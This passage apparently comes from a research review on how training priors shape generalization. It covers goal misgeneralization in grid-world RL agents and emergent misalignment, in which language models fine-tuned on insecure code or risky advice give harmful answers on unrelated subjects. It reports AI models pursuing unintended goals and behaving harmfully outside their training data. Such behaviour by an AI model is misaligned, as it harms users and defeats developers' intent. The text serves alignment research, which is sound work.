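| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 67.3% | 75.7% |

With 30 images, volume alone would have predicted the result of training very badly. The gap between prediction and result was much smaller with 300 or 600 images, although on Fashion-MNIST it was slightly larger with 600 than with 300. Pakman and colleagues use this effect of dataset size to reconcile earlier experiments. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples and found that random networks that fit the data generalize worse than trained ones. They attributed the contrary result of Chiang and colleagues to the choice of initialization and loss. Yang and colleagues used more data and found that typical networks that fit the data often did as well as trained ones, or better.

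This study measured a prior independently of training and compared it with accuracy on ordinary test images, so it doesn't directly address off-distribution behaviour. It still suggests a reason for caution, since even a very large training set may contain little information about unfamiliar situations. If the optimizer's biases matter most where data are scarce, they could also matter a great deal there. Nobody has tested this by measuring volumes for off-distribution behaviour in the same way.

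### Goal misgeneralization

The experiments that bear most directly on goals use agents trained by reinforcement learning. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that learned to play computer-generated games and then failed in slightly modified versions. More varied training helped because it included cases where the intended goal and its substitutes led to different rewards. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues something other than the intended goal, from simple incompetence. A Bayesian classifier that fails on noisy images is an example of incompetence.

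Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied agents that move a mouse around an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the reward is smaller the longer it takes. If the cheese is always in the top-left corner during training, going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same reward. Earlier work had shown that agents trained this way go to the corner even when the cheese is somewhere else.

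Elliott and colleagues placed the cheese at random in some training episodes and in the corner in the rest. When the placement was random in 60% of episodes, agents typically passed through three stages. At first, they moved up or left with equal probability, wherever they were. Later, they still headed for the top left but passed through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, they went straight to the cheese. The researchers estimated the complexity of each policy with a local version of λ, the number that replaces the parameter count in singular learning theory. The estimates for the three stages, averaged over 25 training runs, were 28, 126 and 329.

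They also extended the theory to reinforcement learning. If a policy's regret is the amount by which its expected reward falls short of the best possible, a Bayesian learner should switch from a simpler policy to a more complex one with lower regret after about n episodes, where

n / ln n = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret)

λ differs by about 203 between the second and third stages. If the difference in regret were 0.01, the switch would happen after about 250,000 episodes. If the two policies had the same regret, the switch would never happen, which is consistent with the results for the agents that always found the cheese in the corner.

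The timing of the earlier transition also fits. With a discount factor of 0.97, a ten-step detour reduces the reward by about 26%, compared with 10% at 0.99. Moving at random between up and left therefore loses more reward at 0.97, and agents reached the second stage sooner at that setting.

The complexity estimates come from trained policies, so they explain the order of the stages after the fact. The formula also omits the prior's direct effect on the parameters, which Elliott and colleagues acknowledge can be significant when n is small.

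Heading for the corner counts as an unintended goal if one judges only by behaviour. But the argument about scheming requires an agent to represent the corner internally, and these experiments don't show that the agents did. An agent that moves up or left in every position will end up in the corner without any such representation.

The goal an agent learns can also depend on how much weight training gives to rare cases. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training to maximize average reward with training to minimize the largest regret in any environment. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one episode in 10,000. An agent that ignores those episodes loses at most 0.01% of the maximum average reward, but its regret in them is large. The paper proves that agents can learn the wrong goal when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not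 when it approximately minimizes the largest regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they didn't always find policies that minimize the largest regret.

### Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data

Several solutions can also fit the data used to fine-tune a language model. Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The model could have fitted the same examples by misbehaving only when asked for code. The relevant prior here is the model before fine-tuning.

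Adjusting a small number of parameters is enough to produce the broad effect. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues reproduced it in a 14-billion-parameter model by adding rank-1 adapters to nine layers. A rank-1 adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two vectors. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, this means adjusting 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. It doesn't follow that the narrow solution needs more parameters than the broad one.

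A later comparison by Soligo and others, cited in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), found that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, judged by efficiency and stability. This would help explain why the broad effect is so common. However, the study compared two fine-tuned solutions and didn't measure how probable each was before fine-tuning.

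Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on examples of risky financial advice, trying different learning-rate schedules to find a better-behaved solution. None of the runs combined a similar or lower training loss with much better behaviour on other subjects, and the apparent differences shrank as the researchers evaluated more answers. The experiment shows that a narrow solution is hard to find by this method, but the researchers acknowledge that all the runs may have ended up in the same minimum.

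They also tested whether the model's state before fine-tuning predicts its later answers. They recorded its internal activations as it read each evaluation question, then fine-tuned it and scored how harmful its answers were. A linear model based on the earlier activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores between questions. The scores also correlated, at about 0.3 on average, with those of the original pre-trained model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

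This predicts behaviour outside the fine-tuning data from something measured beforehand. But activations aren't prior probabilities, and fitting the linear model required scores from fine-tuned models. The linear model also predicts which questions will get harmful answers, rather than whether the network will learn the narrow solution or the broad one. Zhang and colleagues add that the starting model can't be the whole explanation, since the same model gives different patterns of answers after fine-tuning on different data. Fine-tuning on even the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment, though less than fine-tuning on the most downvoted ones.

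Whether a model appears to have learned the narrow or the broad solution also depends on how researchers test it. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer evaluation prompts substantially change the measured misalignment. According to *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, misalignment appears more readily when the evaluation prompts have a similar underlying structure to the fine-tuning prompts. A model with the broad solution may therefore misbehave on some unrelated subjects but not others. All these studies score individual answers. A poor score doesn't show that a model has acquired a goal, because it can give harmful answers on many subjects without trying to bring about any particular outcome.
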